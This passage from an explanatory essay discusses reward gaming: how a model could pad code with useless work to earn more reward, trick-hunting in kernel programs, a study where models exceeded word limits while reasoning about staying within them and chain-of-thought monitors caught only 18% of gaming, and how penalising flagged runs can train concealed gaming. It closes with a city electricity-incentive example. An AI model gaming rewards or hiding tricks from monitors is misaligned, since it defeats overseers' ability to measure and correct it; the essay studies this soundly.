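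Liu and colleagues therefore added a second measure to the reward, the share of running time spent in the new code. They also discarded training examples in which this share was below 30%. After these changes, the proportion of programs at least 1.2 times as fast rose substantially. By the end of training, their smaller model reached that speed on 20.0% of medium-level tasks, up from 5.6% before reinforcement learning, though other changes to the training also contributed.

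A model could raise the second measure by making its new code slower. Liu and colleagues expected the reward for speed to prevent this, but it does so only below the cap of 3. Suppose the reference takes 100 milliseconds and the model's program takes 20, half of it in the new code. The speed-up of 5 counts as 3, and the share is 0.5. Adding 13 milliseconds of useless work to the new code would keep the speed-up just above 3 and raise the share to about 0.7, so the slower program would earn more. Speed-ups above 3 were rare, so this probably mattered little.

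### Reviewing runs without teaching concealment

Developers can also review what a model did in each run. After programs passed an automatic check, Tehrani and colleagues used GPT-5 to search them for a list of known tricks, such as adding zeros to the data so that a new kernel appeared to be doing something. GPT-5 could also report tricks that were not on the list.

Reading the model's reasoning may reveal much less. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three models with rewards that conflicted with their instructions. In one task, the instructions set a word limit, but only answers that exceeded it earned a reward. All three models learned to exceed the limit every time. Their answers could be three times the limit, even though they mostly reasoned about staying within it.

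Across this task and two others, a monitoring model that was given the instructions and the reasoning, but not the answers, flagged only 18% of the runs that involved gaming. In the length task, counting the words would have caught every case. This is a strong reason not to rely on reasoning alone, though reviewing runs may still be useful.

Yan and Hewitt did not penalise models that the monitor caught, so the models had no direct incentive to hide anything. A penalty could make detection harder. Suppose 60 of 100 runs are honest and earn 0.5 each, while 40 involve gaming and would earn 1 each. In 30 of the 40, the model writes about the trick in its reasoning. If the developer gives those 30 no reward, the other ten score highest, and training makes gaming without mentioning it more common. Yan and Hewitt cite five studies from 2025 and 2026 that found that training against a monitor can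 make misbehaviour harder to detect.

The risk is probably lower when the detector measures what the program did. A model can easily leave a trick out of its reasoning, but it must run some new code to pass a check that the new code ran. Developers can also keep some detectors out of the reward and use them only to estimate how often gaming occurs. But training will then keep reinforcing the gaming those detectors find until someone fixes the measurement.

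Yan and Hewitt tried to make gaming easier to spot in a model's reasoning without knowing the trick in advance. They had a language model compare high-reward and low-reward runs, guess what the reward favoured, and add that guess to the instructions during training. Detection scores rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. The method doesn't make gaming rarer, so it is more useful for finding a faulty reward than for training a model that people will use.

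### How to judge a scheme

Someone judging a scheme should name the harm it is meant to reduce before looking at the incentive. Suppose the substation that supplies a city district with electricity is close to its limit on summer evenings. The city pays each of 50 supermarkets $2,000 if it keeps its use of grid electricity below a target from five to eight o'clock on hot days. A supermarket that runs its own diesel generator reduces the load on the substation but probably makes air pollution worse, so whether it has helped depends on which harm the city wants to reduce.

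The next step is to list the unmeasured ways a supermarket could meet the target. It could move frozen food to a nearby warehouse on the same substation, or let its freezers warm up, then run them harder after eight. It could also meet the target because the summer was cool.

The city can then estimate the real share of the reported cut using a meter that the supermarkets do not control. Suppose the supermarkets' meters show a total cut of 5 MW compared with last summer, but evening demand at their substation has fallen by only 2 MW more than at a similar substation outside the scheme. The real share is about 40%, assuming nothing else changed demand in one district but not the other.

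This estimate can decide whether the scheme is worth having. Suppose a cut of 4 MW would let the city put off a $2 million substation upgrade for a year, saving $120,000 in interest. If the cut is as large as the supermarkets' readings indicate, the city gains $20,000 after paying $100,000 for the scheme. But if the real cut is only 2 MW, the city pays the $100,000 and still has to upgrade the substation.

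The city should choose a design only after that, and the choice depends on what explains the missing 3 MW. If supermarkets moved the load to warehouses, the city should count those meters too. If demand jumps after eight, it should measure over a longer window. If the summer was cool, it should use a baseline that adjusts for the weather. These changes are worth making if they bring the real cut up to 4 MW and cost less than $20,000 a year. Otherwise, the city should end the payments and upgrade the substation.
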